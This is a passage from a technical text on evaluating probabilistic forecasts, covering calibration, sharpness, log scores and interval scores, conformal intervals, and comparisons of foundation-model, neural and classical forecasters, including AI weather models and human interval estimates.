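| Noisy, recalibrated | 95% | 4.53 | 0.203 | 0 | 1.563 |
| Noisy, widened | 95% | 4.80 | 0.203 | 0.059 | 1.622 |
| Noisy | 89% | 3.92 | 0.203 | 0.106 | 1.669 |
| Climatological | 95% | 5.54 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |
| Wrong sign | 62% | 3.92 | 0.347 | 2.000 | 3.419 |

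Widening the intervals corrects their coverage at every level, but the forecaster still overreacts to the noisy signal, so recalibration gives narrower intervals and a better score than widening does. The forecaster with the wrong sign has as much resolution as the ideal forecaster but by far the worst score. Reversing the sign would make its forecasts match the ideal forecaster's.

Estimating these terms from data is hard for full distributions, because an evaluator rarely sees the same forecast twice. Pohle therefore applied the decomposition to means and quantiles. The mean forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. They showed no sign of miscalibration, so the cause was a loss of resolution. In the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and growth, resolution fell towards zero at longer horizons and miscalibration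 often increased.

### Reading the numbers together

The next table lists combinations of the three numbers that evaluators are likely to see. "Wide", "narrow", "high" and "low" are relative to a baseline forecast of the same outcomes, such as a climatological forecast.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | NLPD | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Narrow | High | Overconfidence | Is the PIT histogram U-shaped? Is the NLPD above the mean entropy? |
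| Too low | Narrow | Low | Good information, spread slightly too small | Widen by a factor estimated from earlier outcomes and score again |
| Too low | Similar | High | Bias, or a change in conditions | Count misses at each end and look at their dates |
| About right | Wide | High | Little information, or bias offset by extra width | Count misses at each end; check whether the centres follow the outcomes |
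| About right | Similar or narrow | High | A few enormous misses, the wrong shape, or intervals too narrow in hard cases | List the worst scores; check coverage at 50% and 99%, and by width |
| About right | Narrow | Low | Real skill, or a model that had already seen the outcomes | Confirm that the outcomes were new |
| About right | Similar | Extremely low | Spikes on rounded values | Score the probability of each recorded value |
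| About right | Wide | Low | Separate peaks, or another unusual shape | Plot some of the densities |
| Too high | Wide | High | Underconfidence | Is the PIT histogram humped? Is the NLPD below the mean entropy? |

These diagnoses are starting points, since several faults can occur together. NLPD alone would not distinguish the first row from the last, as the narrow and wide forecasters with equal scores showed. Coverage and mean width together would not detect the fault in the previous section's rule whose intervals shrank to nothing when uncertainty was greatest.

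The combination of good coverage, ordinary width and a high NLPD is the easiest to overlook. In the earlier case of a normal forecast for Student's *t* outcomes, the 95% intervals have almost the right coverage and are only 7% wider than they should be. However, the expected NLPD is 0.19 nats above that of the correct distribution, mostly because the forecast has the wrong shape.

### Calibrated but sharper than the truth

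If calibration means only a flat PIT histogram, a calibrated forecaster can be sharper on average than the true distributions. Gneiting and colleagues show how to construct such a forecaster, and their method also works for the seasonal example, which has equal numbers of winter evenings (standard deviation 1 GW) and summer nights (0.3 GW). The forecaster knows the means. In winter they issue an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.6 GW. In summer they halve both standard deviations, to 0.5 and 0.3 GW.

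| | True distributions | This forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, winter | 95% | 91% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, summer | 95% | 99.5% |
| Coverage overall | 95% | 95% |
| Mean width (GW) | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Mean variance (GW²) | 0.545 | 0.425 |
| Expected NLPD (nats) | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Suppose the forecast's quantile at level *p* is *x* above the mean in winter and *x*/2 above it in summer. The shares of outcomes below these quantiles are Φ(*x*) in winter and Φ(*x*/0.6) in summer. Their average is the winter forecast's cumulative probability at *x*, which is *p*, so overall coverage is exactly right at every level. But the forecaster is overconfident in winter and underconfident in summer, which worsens the log score.

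Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, tried to prove that a forecaster with uniform PIT values never has a smaller mean variance than the truth. The seasonal forecaster contradicts that result. The proof treats the PIT value as independent of which forecast produced it, but the seasonal forecaster's extreme PIT values come mostly from winter. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that Pal published a counterexample the following year.

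That paper also has an example in which entropy and variance rank forecasters differently by sharpness. The outcome is always uniform between 0 and 1. On half the occasions the forecaster gives probability ½ to the lowest third of the range and ½ to the rest, and on the other half they give the mirror image. Every central interval has exactly the right coverage and the same width as the true distribution's interval. The forecast's entropy is 0.059 nats lower than the true distribution's, but its variance is slightly larger. Its expected NLPD is 0.057 nats higher than the true distribution's, so the log score detects a fault that comparing central intervals cannot.

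Tsyplakov shows that the principle holds if forecasters must be auto-calibrated. An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected NLPD equals the mean entropy of their forecasts, and the same is true of a forecaster who issues the true distributions. No one can have a lower expected NLPD than the forecaster who issues the true distributions, so no auto-calibrated forecaster can have a lower mean entropy. The same argument, with squared error in place of the log score, shows that no auto-calibrated forecaster can have a lower mean variance.

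An evaluator who maximises sharpness subject to calibration can choose the wrong forecaster if they measure sharpness by mean interval width. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 0.1 GW on 96% of evenings and 5 GW on the other 4%. One forecaster knows which evenings are which and issues correct normal distributions, with 95% intervals that average 1.16 GW wide. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, whose 95% interval is 0.50 GW wide. Both are auto-calibrated and both cover 95% of outcomes. The second forecaster's intervals are narrower on average because they miss nearly all of the high-variance evenings, which are rare enough to fit within the permitted 5%. The first forecaster has the better expected scores, with an NLPD 0.15 nats lower and a 95% interval score of 1.4 GW against 6.5 GW.

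Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, note that different proper scores can rank the same auto-calibrated forecasters differently. They propose a stronger condition: a forecaster is cross-calibrated if their PIT values remain uniform whatever they and their competitors predict. Such a forecaster makes the best use of everyone's information, so every proper score ranks them first and sharpness needs no separate check. In the example above, the ignorant forecaster fails this test because their PIT values are extreme whenever the informed forecaster predicts a difficult evening. Often, though, no forecaster is cross-calibrated, and the condition then gives no ranking.

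### Ranking by one score

Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, reject the sharpness criterion. They argue that the example with four forecasters is unrealistic for time series, and that existing methods, including ones from information theory, can distinguish competing forecasts in a more realistic example. In a comment on their paper, Tsyplakov defends the principle as true but agrees that a separate sharpness criterion is unnecessary, because a proper score already balances sharpness against calibration. He also describes a time series whose next value depends on the last in a way too complicated for ordinary PIT tests to detect. A standard normal forecast passes these tests, but a forecaster who knew the rule could do far better, and comparing average scores would show this. Tsyplakov concedes that this example is artificial too.

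Requiring calibration before considering anything else can rule out useful forecasters, because real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated. In Pohle's example, the noisy forecaster's 95% intervals cover 89% of outcomes, so a strict evaluator with enough data would reject that forecaster and keep the climatological one. But the noisy forecaster has the better NLPD, 1.669 nats against 1.766, and provides information that recalibration could make more useful.

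Forecasters can also exploit a calibration requirement. In *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, Taylor (2020) constructs a useless forecast that passes the usual tests on any data. Each day the forecaster draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, then gives probability *u* to a value far below anything possible and 1 − *u* to a value far above. The outcome always lands between the two, so the probability forecast below it, its PIT value, is always *u*, and the PIT values are uniform and independent. The forecast's log score is infinitely bad and its 95% intervals are usually enormous. Taylor worries that an evaluator who puts calibration first could still prefer it to a forecast that has a better score but fails the test. He therefore adds the forecast's median to a standard calibration test. If the forecaster is honest, the median should not help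 predict the PIT value, but in this forecast a low median always goes with a high PIT value.

A score can rank the true distribution below a wrong one when there are too few forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, used simulations to compare four fitted distributions with the true one. When the true distribution was a Gumbel, which is skewed, the CRPS ranked it third after 1,000 forecasts, although the log score had the order right. After a million forecasts, all the scores agreed on the order. They recommend using several scores and giving confidence intervals.

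Reporting several scores is useful, but it lets an author emphasise whichever one favours their method. Naming one proper score in advance to rank the methods prevents this, and coverage and width can then help explain the differences. For example, if NLPD is the main score and one method is 0.1 nats worse than another, low coverage with narrow intervals suggests that widening the intervals may close the gap, while correct coverage with wide intervals suggests that the method needs better information.

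The argument for a single score is weaker when someone outside the evaluation sets the required coverage, as banking regulators did for value at risk. A method that misses too often then fails the requirement, however good its average score. The evaluator can recalibrate every method on earlier outcomes, then check that coverage is acceptable and compare scores on later ones. This keeps the requirement without rejecting an informative forecaster whose coverage a simple adjustment can correct.

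## Statistical, neural and conformal forecasts compared

Forecasters can narrow their intervals by shrinking every distribution by the same factor, which takes no new knowledge but lowers coverage. They can also learn more about the outcome, which makes their errors smaller, so narrower intervals can keep the same coverage.

Suppose a forecaster's errors in evening demand are normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW. The table compares the correct forecast with two ways of making its 80% interval a fifth narrower.

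| Forecast | Width of 80% interval (GW) | Coverage | Expected interval score (GW) | Expected NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.56 | 80% | 3.51 | 1.42 |
| Same information, distributions shrunk by 20% | 2.05 | 69% | 3.64 | 1.48 |
| Better information, errors 20% smaller | 2.05 | 80% | 2.81 | 1.20 |

Shrinking the distributions lowers coverage by 11 percentage points but worsens the interval score by only 4%, whereas better information improves that score by 20%. Score differences between real forecasting methods therefore often reflect information more than calibration.

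### Monthly series from the M4 competition

*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) forecasts the final 18 months of 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition whose data researchers still use to compare methods. It includes several foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further training. One of these models, TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, predicts only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, so the comparison uses 80% intervals.

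| Method | Type | Coverage of 80% intervals | Scaled interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Foundation model | 80.1% | 4.40 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 78.3% | 4.47 |
| TimesFM-3 | Foundation model | 76.1% | 4.54 |
| Average of three classical methods | Classical | 78.9% | 4.76 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Classical | 77.9% | 4.91 |
| Theta | Classical | 72.3% | 5.36 |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats last year's value | 78.0% | 6.56 |

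Automatic ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and errors, has the same coverage as the seasonal naive method but a 25% better interval score. TimesFM-3 has slightly lower coverage than both but a better interval score, because its smaller errors improved the score much more than its shortfall in coverage worsened it.

The same study also forecast these series from up to three starting points each. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes, and the classical average's covered 80.1%. The two methods' quantile losses were almost identical, at 0.363 and 0.365.

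The foundation models may have an unfair advantage, because nobody can rule out that they saw some of the M4 data in training. Even so, four of the original competition entries made better point forecasts than any of the foundation models.

### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

To avoid leaked data, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 new series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). Every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods' settings were chosen automatically.

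Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes, depending on history length. But coverage for individual combinations of process and history length ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Chance can't explain a figure as low as 58%, because the standard error with 200 series would be only 2.8 points even if all 12 outcomes in a series always fell inside or outside their intervals together.

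The next table averages over the four history lengths, so each row describes 800 series. The interval scores are for 80% intervals and are relative to the error of a naive forecast.

| Process | Coverage, TimesFM-3 | Coverage, automatic ARIMA | Score, TimesFM-3 | Score, automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 81.7% | 77.7% | 6.05 | 6.36 |
| Autoregression with moving average | 81.7% | 76.6% | 6.86 | 6.98 |
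| Wandering series with drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 21.24 | 22.03 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 5.69 | 5.65 |
| Trend and season that evolve slowly | 81.8% | 72.4% | 3.98 | 4.29 |
| Level with a sudden jump | 85.9% | 98.6% | 4.55 | 7.53 |
| S-shaped growth | 84.5% | 83.3% | 4.55 | 5.17 |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8% | 83.6% | 3.54 | 4.40 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 80.7% | 76.0% | 5.67 | 5.82 |

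Over the 36 combinations, TimesFM-3's coverage was off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 6.6 points for automatic ARIMA, the best of the classical methods. Automatic ARIMA's average coverage is closer to the nominal 80% (79.4%, against 81.4% for TimesFM-3) only because its 98.6% coverage on the jump process offsets shortfalls elsewhere. Without that process, automatic ARIMA averages 77.0% and TimesFM-3 80.9%. TimesFM-3 also had the best interval score in 22 of the 36 combinations.

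In the jump process, the level shifts by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the history. The 80% intervals from every classical method covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. Those from TimesFM-3 covered 82.8% to 88.9%, were about half as wide, and had the best interval score at every history length.

The classical intervals were so wide because models that assume a constant error variance treat the jump as an ordinary error. In a history of 24 observations, one error of ten standard deviations raises the average squared error from 1 to about 5 times the noise variance. This more than doubles the interval width, even though the series is no harder to predict after the jump than before.

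Most of this difference in width comes from how the intervals are scaled. If the errors were normal, reducing automatic ARIMA's coverage from 98.6% to 80% would almost halve the width of its intervals, and reducing TimesFM-3's from 85.9% to 80% would narrow its intervals by 13%. Automatic ARIMA's intervals would then be about 20% wider than TimesFM-3's, rather than twice as wide. This is consistent with the point forecasts, where automatic ARIMA's errors were about 4% larger.

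The results for seasonal series depend on how much history is available. With 24 months of data, automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and on the seasonal ARIMA process its point errors were 73% larger than TimesFM-3's. With 48 months or more, its point errors were 21–24% smaller.

On intermittent demand series, where about 70% of the values are zero, TimesFM-3's quantile loss was about 15% lower than that of the classical methods. Part of this advantage comes from the shape of the classical forecasts, whose normal intervals give some probability to negative demand. However, using the deciles of each series' own history as the forecast would have done slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every history length.

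Because the test series are simulated, TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised their outcomes. It may still have been trained on similar processes, since Google included synthetic series in its training data. The nine simulated processes resemble only about half of the real series in the M4 monthly data, by the study's measure of similarity.

### How coverage changes with the horizon

Forecasts further ahead need wider intervals, and a method that widens them too slowly loses coverage. Ebrahim and colleagues generated the nine processes again with 48 values to forecast:

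| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 78.8% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 78.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 76.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Average of three classical methods | 78.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

The decline affects both neural and classical methods. TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA lose 3 to 4 points, while the older TimesFM-2.5 loses 7.

*TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) reports a much steeper decline for a very small neural network with 146,505 parameters. In tests on 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon from a public benchmark, its 80% intervals covered 83.0% of outcomes at short horizons, 67.4% at medium ones and 60.0% at long ones, and 68.0% overall. The gap between short and long horizons was slightly larger, at 25.9 points, among the 14 datasets that appear at all three horizons, so the different mix of datasets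 at longer horizons doesn't explain the decline.

The likely cause is that TinyCast produces long forecasts in blocks of 48 steps. It predicts one block, adds the median forecast to the history as if it were observed data, and then predicts the next. The second block therefore does not account for the uncertainty in the first.

A random walk, in which each value equals the last plus independent noise, shows how severe this can be. The true standard deviation after *h* steps is proportional to √*h*. A forecaster who knows the process but restarts from the median every 48 steps has the correct spread up to step 48. At step 49, the forecaster states the spread for a single step, which is one-seventh of the true standard deviation, so the 80% interval covers only 15% of outcomes. The stated spread then grows within the block, and coverage recovers to 63% by step 96. At step 720, the longest horizon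 in the tests, coverage is 26% even at the end of a block. Many real series return towards a typical level or pattern, so their uncertainty grows more slowly.

Steinhauser tried feeding back a randomly sampled quantile instead of the median. Long-horizon coverage rose from 60.0% to 66.3%, and the intervals became 16% wider. If the errors were normal, widening every interval by 16% would have raised coverage to about 67%, so sampling improved coverage no more than widening alone would have. Under the same assumption, reaching 80% coverage would take intervals about 52% wider than the original ones.

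The sampled quantile improved the interval score in 39 of the 44 combinations that need more than one block. But the benchmark computes this score for 95% intervals, and TinyCast predicts only the 10% to 90% quantiles, so the software has to extrapolate the tails. Evaluators who care about 95% intervals should be cautious about ranking such models by this score.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts the spread of a forecaster's distributions using the errors of earlier forecasts. For normal forecasts, let *m* be the mean squared standardised error of those earlier forecasts, which is 1 when the spread is right. As with the air-pressure forecasts, multiplying every standard deviation by √*m* gives the lowest NLPD on the outcomes used to calculate *m*. This reduces NLPD by the amount derived earlier for a wrong spread, with a spread ratio of 1/√*m*.

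The next table shows how this changes the three measures when the means are right but every distribution is too narrow, or too wide, by the same factor. Coverage afterwards is 95% in every row.

| Mean squared standardised error *m* | Width multiplied by | Coverage of 95% intervals before | Reduction in NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.32 |
| 1.25 | 1.12 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 83% | 0.15 |
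| 4 | 2 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 47.2 |

Recalibrating forecasts whose intervals cover 92% of outcomes, slightly below the nominal level, hardly changes the NLPD, though an evaluator with enough forecasts can easily detect the shortfall. Correcting a severe shortfall changes the NLPD a great deal. Recalibration doesn't move the means, so the point forecasts stay the same in both cases.

Severe shortfalls in coverage are common in neural networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation. Developers usually train these networks by minimising the NLPD on past data. The log score of a single observation is lowest when the stated standard deviation, σ, equals the size of the error. A large enough network can fit every training observation exactly, including its noise. As the errors approach zero, so does the best σ, and the loss falls without limit. On new observations, the errors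 are as large as the noise, but the stated standard deviations are close to zero.

Data are heteroskedastic when the spread of the outcomes varies from case to case. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that many existing methods for training neural networks worked well if the developer set some data aside and used it to recalibrate the predicted spread. Without that step, the networks' uncertainty estimates were extremely poor.

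If a forecaster is overconfident in winter and underconfident in summer, the evaluator needs a separate correction factor for each season, or a model of how the spread varies, because a single factor can't correct both errors.

### Conformal intervals from too few errors

By the rank argument given earlier, a conformal method needs at least 19 past errors to produce a finite 95% interval, and at least nine to produce a finite 90% interval.

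Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, checked 13 packages and found that two popular forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, use only two past errors by default. Both libraries still return a finite interval labeled 90% and give no warning. On 4,000 simulated series, these intervals covered 63–65% of outcomes.

Increasing the number of errors helps, but these libraries also use the ordinary 90% quantile of the errors, without the correction that the conformal guarantee needs. With *n* sorted errors, that quantile lies at position 1 + 0.9(*n* − 1), interpolating between neighbours where necessary. The next error falls below the *k*th smallest with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), so coverage is approximately

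$$\frac{1+0.9(n-1)}{n+1}$$

This gives 63% for two errors, 83% for ten, 86% for twenty and 88% for fifty.

Manokhin then used real data on daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River and hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. For each series, the methods placed 90% intervals around identical point forecasts, up to 7 days or 24 hours ahead. There were about 1,390 outcomes at each horizon.

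| Method | Births: coverage | Births: median width | River: coverage | River: median width | Electricity: coverage | Electricity: median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| statsforecast, 2 errors | 61.1% | 518 | 66.0% | 10.7 | 64.7% | 1,015 |
| statsforecast, 10 errors | 80.8% | 890 | 79.2% | 29.0 | 82.4% | 1,839 |
| Split conformal, all known errors | 91.0% | 1,234 | 91.3% | 74.8 | 90.8% | 2,393 |
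| AcMCP, simplified | 89.9% | 2,025 | 89.7% | 233 | 89.3% | 5,941 |

Because the point forecasts are identical, the extra coverage in the split conformal row comes entirely from the intervals. AcMCP adjusts its widths after each hit or miss, and the version here omits the part that predicts future errors. It had about the same coverage as split conformal prediction, but its median widths were 1.6 to 3.1 times as large. Manokhin wrote the package that produced the last two rows, so he had an interest in showing the fault in statsforecast, but the low coverage of statsforecast also follows from the formula above, without any data.

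The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference depends on sometimes issuing an infinite interval. The libraries MAPIE and TorchCP keep the working miss rate within fixed limits, which weakens the response to a run of misses. With a target miss rate of 10%, MAPIE's version missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes on three drifting series. It missed 10.1% on independent data, so an ordinary test on such data would not have revealed the problem.

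Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared methods of building 90% intervals around automatic ARIMA forecasts for the next 12 months, using more than 3,000 series of monthly sales. Three methods covered less than 90% of the actual values: the conformal intervals built into statsforecast, EnbPI and SPCI. Sabashvili kept the default settings for methods that needed tuning, so the faults Manokhin found may explain the result for statsforecast.

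Among the methods that reached 90% coverage, split conformal prediction with a separate width for each horizon had the best interval score. The ARIMA model's normal intervals came next, ahead of adaptive conformal inference. The adaptive method's ability to respond to change didn't outweigh its disadvantages on these series.

Another conformal method had enough coverage but a worse score because its intervals were designed to have a 90% chance of containing all 12 monthly values together. It divided the permitted 10% miss rate by 12, so each month's interval had about 99% nominal coverage. Scoring these as 90% intervals penalises their extra width.

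### When the narrowest method scores worse

Wang and Girolimetto found that the conformal method with the narrowest intervals did not have the best score. They compared five methods on New South Wales electricity prices in April 2026. Each method put 90% intervals around the market operator's price forecasts for the next four quarter-hours, with about 2,400 intervals at each horizon. Widths and scores are in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

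| Method | How it sets the interval | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Quantiles of recent errors | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 |
| Weighted split | The same, with more weight on the latest errors | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 |
| Adaptive | Changes the working miss rate after each outcome | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 |
| PID control | Changes the width after each outcome and uses the latest error to predict the next | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 |
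| AcMCP | Like PID control, but models how errors at different horizons are related | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 |

AcMCP's intervals were 5.8 dollars narrower on average than those of split conformal prediction, but its average penalty for misses (the interval score minus the width) was 6.9 dollars higher. With both methods, outcomes outside the interval were about 19 dollars from its nearer end on average. AcMCP's penalty was higher because it missed 11.1% of outcomes, compared with 9.5% for split conformal prediction. The interval scores differ by only about 1%, which is too little to show that split conformal prediction is better in general.

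At 15 minutes ahead, PID control's intervals averaged 26.2 dollars wide, compared with 38.4 for split conformal prediction, and coverage was almost the same (89.5% and 90.5%). The operator's errors at this horizon tended to persist, so PID control could narrow its intervals by using the latest error to predict the next one.

At 60 minutes the advantage reversed. PID control's intervals averaged 81.2 dollars wide, and those of split conformal prediction averaged 67.8. If the correlation between the latest known error and the next one is ρ, subtracting the latest error multiplies the error variance by 2(1 − ρ), which reduces the variance only when ρ is above 0.5. If the methods differed in no other way, the widths are consistent with a ρ of about 0.77 at 15 minutes and 0.28 at 60 minutes.

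A method can also score better by giving up coverage. The conformal-tights package calculates two calibrated intervals for each case and returns the narrower one. In Manokhin's tests on five datasets with 5,000 training cases each, the two intervals separately covered 90.6% and 91.3%, against a target of 90%, but the narrower of the two covered 87.2%. Choosing the narrower interval favours intervals that are too narrow by chance.

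But these intervals had a better interval score than two standard conformal methods on four of the five datasets. A user who wants the best average trade-off between width and misses might reasonably prefer them. They would not suit a user who must meet a 90% coverage requirement, and the package doesn't report their lower coverage.

### Correcting AI weather forecasts

Weather services express uncertainty by running a model many times to produce an ensemble of possible forecasts. A 90% interval spans the ensemble's 5th to 95th percentiles. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) examined three leading AI weather models: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. They studied forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation around the world from 2022 to 2024, mainly five days ahead.

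Most of the ensembles were overconfident, although NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals contained the observed value too often at nominal levels below 90%. GenCast's temperature intervals had better coverage over the ocean than over land, and the reverse was true of NeuralGCM's.

Some of the undercoverage would occur even with a perfect model, because the ensembles are small. AIFS-ENS had 25 members in this study. If the members and the outcome were independent draws from one distribution, interpolating the 5th and 95th percentiles in the usual way would give about 83% coverage. With NeuralGCM's 51 members, it would be about 87%. Larger ensembles would remove this part of the shortfall but not the part caused by model errors.

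Asch and colleagues corrected the intervals with a form of adaptive conformal inference, allowing for the five-day wait before each outcome is known. They made a separate correction for each place, variable, horizon and coverage level. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in a matter of days, and was closer to the target than coverage from an established statistical correction that fits a parametric distribution to the ensemble.

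The correction left the CRPS almost unchanged. Asch and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider intervals did not reduce skill, but the CRPS is also not very sensitive to moderate errors in spread. If a normal forecast's standard deviation is 20% too small, its 90% intervals cover only 81% of outcomes, but its expected CRPS is just 1.1% worse than the correct forecast's. This low sensitivity may also help explain how a model trained on the CRPS, such as AIFS-ENS, can remain overconfident.

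Coverage was lower on extreme days, defined as those when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures but made little difference for extreme precipitation.

Low coverage on days of extreme weather doesn't by itself show that a forecast is miscalibrated, because the evaluator has selected the days by their outcomes. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the upper end of the climatological forecaster's 90% interval is the 95th percentile of the long-run distribution, so the interval misses every outcome above that. Even the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals cover only about 60% of those outcomes. A fairer check would select the days when the model had forecast a high chance of extreme weather.

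The method moves both ends of an interval outward or inward together, so it can't remove a bias. It also treats each place and variable separately, so it doesn't preserve the relationships between them. The corrected intervals therefore can't give the chance of heavy rain in two neighbouring valleys on the same day.

### Accuracy and uncertainty from different models

The model with the smallest errors doesn't always estimate its uncertainty best. Jordahn and colleagues compared ways of training neural networks on QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules. The next table gives their results for two properties, internal energy and free energy, averaged over three training runs.

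| Training method | Internal energy: mean absolute error | Internal energy: NLPD | Free energy: mean absolute error | Free energy: NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread for every molecule | 5.64 | −2.85 | 7.21 | −2.74 |
| Spread fitted afterwards on separate data | 5.64 | −3.46 | 7.21 | −3.16 |
| Mean and spread trained together (β-NLL) | 5.48 | −2.86 | 7.11 | −2.90 |
| Spread trained without affecting the mean ("faithful") | 5.62 | −2.32 | 7.21 | −1.48 |

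Training the mean and spread together with a reweighted loss gave the smallest errors for both internal energy and free energy. But fitting the spread afterwards, on data the network had not trained on, gave a better negative log predictive density (NLPD), by 0.60 nats for internal energy and 0.26 for free energy.

The first two rows of the table use identical point predictions. For internal energy, letting the spread vary between molecules lowered the NLPD by 0.61 nats, equivalent to 1.8 times as much density on the outcomes. If the forecasts were close to normal and the mean squared standardised error was 1 in both cases, the geometric mean interval width must have fallen by almost half. This is also a gain in information, but about which predictions to trust rather than about the energies themselves.

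A varying spread can also make forecasts worse. For free energy, the "faithful" method had the same mean absolute error as the network with a constant spread, but its NLPD was 1.26 nats higher. That figure varied a lot between training runs.

Economic forecasts show a similar split between accuracy and coverage. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, again with 80% intervals:

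| Method | Scaled absolute error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Scaled quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 91.3% | 0.241 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 86.4% | 0.229 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 79.8% | 0.245 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 83.8% | 0.242 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 91.1% | 0.381 |

Automatic ARIMA had the smallest errors, Chronos-2 had the most accurate coverage and TiRex had the best quantile loss. Automatic ARIMA's intervals were too wide for its errors, so narrowing them might have improved its quantile loss. Chronos-2 would need better point forecasts to improve its quantile loss. On the M4 series, automatic ARIMA's coverage was slightly too low, at 77.9%, so a correction estimated from those series would have widened its intervals for the economic data even further.

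These rankings are uncertain. Statistical tests found no significant differences in point accuracy among the methods, except that the seasonal naive method was clearly worse. All 101 series also describe one economy over the same 18 months, so an unusually calm or turbulent period could have shifted every method's coverage in the same direction.

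## Intervals stated by people and by language models

An engineer says there is a 90% chance that evening electricity demand will be between 28 and 32 GW. An evaluator can check whether demand falls inside this interval and calculate its width and interval score. But the engineer hasn't said how the probability varies inside or outside the interval, so the evaluator has no density from which to calculate a log score.

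### The same interval under two shapes

To calculate a log score, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose the engineer's distribution is symmetric, with 5% of the probability beyond each end of the interval. A normal distribution with mean 30 GW and standard deviation 1.22 GW fits. So does a Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a higher peak and heavier tails.

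| Demand (GW) | Log score, normal (nats) | Log score, Student's *t* (nats) | Interval score (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 31 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 33 | 4.16 | 4.12 | 24 |
| 36 | 13.29 | 6.58 | 84 |

At 36 GW the evaluator's choice of shape changes the score by 6.7 nats, although the engineer gave the same answer in both cases.

The choice of shape can also reverse a ranking. If a second engineer gives an interval of 27 to 33 GW and demand turns out to be 31.25 GW, the first engineer scores 0.11 nats better under the normal shape and 0.12 nats worse under Student's *t*. The interval score doesn't require assuming a shape.

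Evaluators who want a log score can ask forecasters for more than an interval. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters divides the possible values of inflation and other quantities into ranges, and asks each economist for the probability of every range. The New York Fed describes the ranges as "less than 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 2" and so on. An evaluator can then score the probability the economist gave to the range that contained the outcome, without guessing the shape of the economist's distribution.

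### How often people's intervals contain the answer

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Alpert and Raiffa asked untrained people to state quantiles of unknown quantities. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), Andrew Gelman quotes their finding that twice as many true values fell outside the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles as inside it. Coverage was therefore about 33% instead of 50%.

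Psychologists usually call empirical coverage the hit rate. Moore and Healy reviewed research on overconfidence and reported that people's 90% intervals contain the answer less than 50% of the time. They call excessive certainty about one's own accuracy "overprecision". If a forecaster's errors are normal and centred correctly, a 50% hit rate means that the 90% intervals are 41% as wide as they should be. Converting those intervals to normal distributions gives an expected log score 1.58 nats worse than the correct forecast's.

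Expertise doesn't necessarily raise the hit rate. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), asked information technology (IT) professionals and UC San Diego students for intervals about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

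An evaluator needs more than hit rates to see that the experts knew more than the novices. If the experts' errors and interval widths are both 30% smaller than the novices', for example, their interval score is 30% better at the same hit rate.

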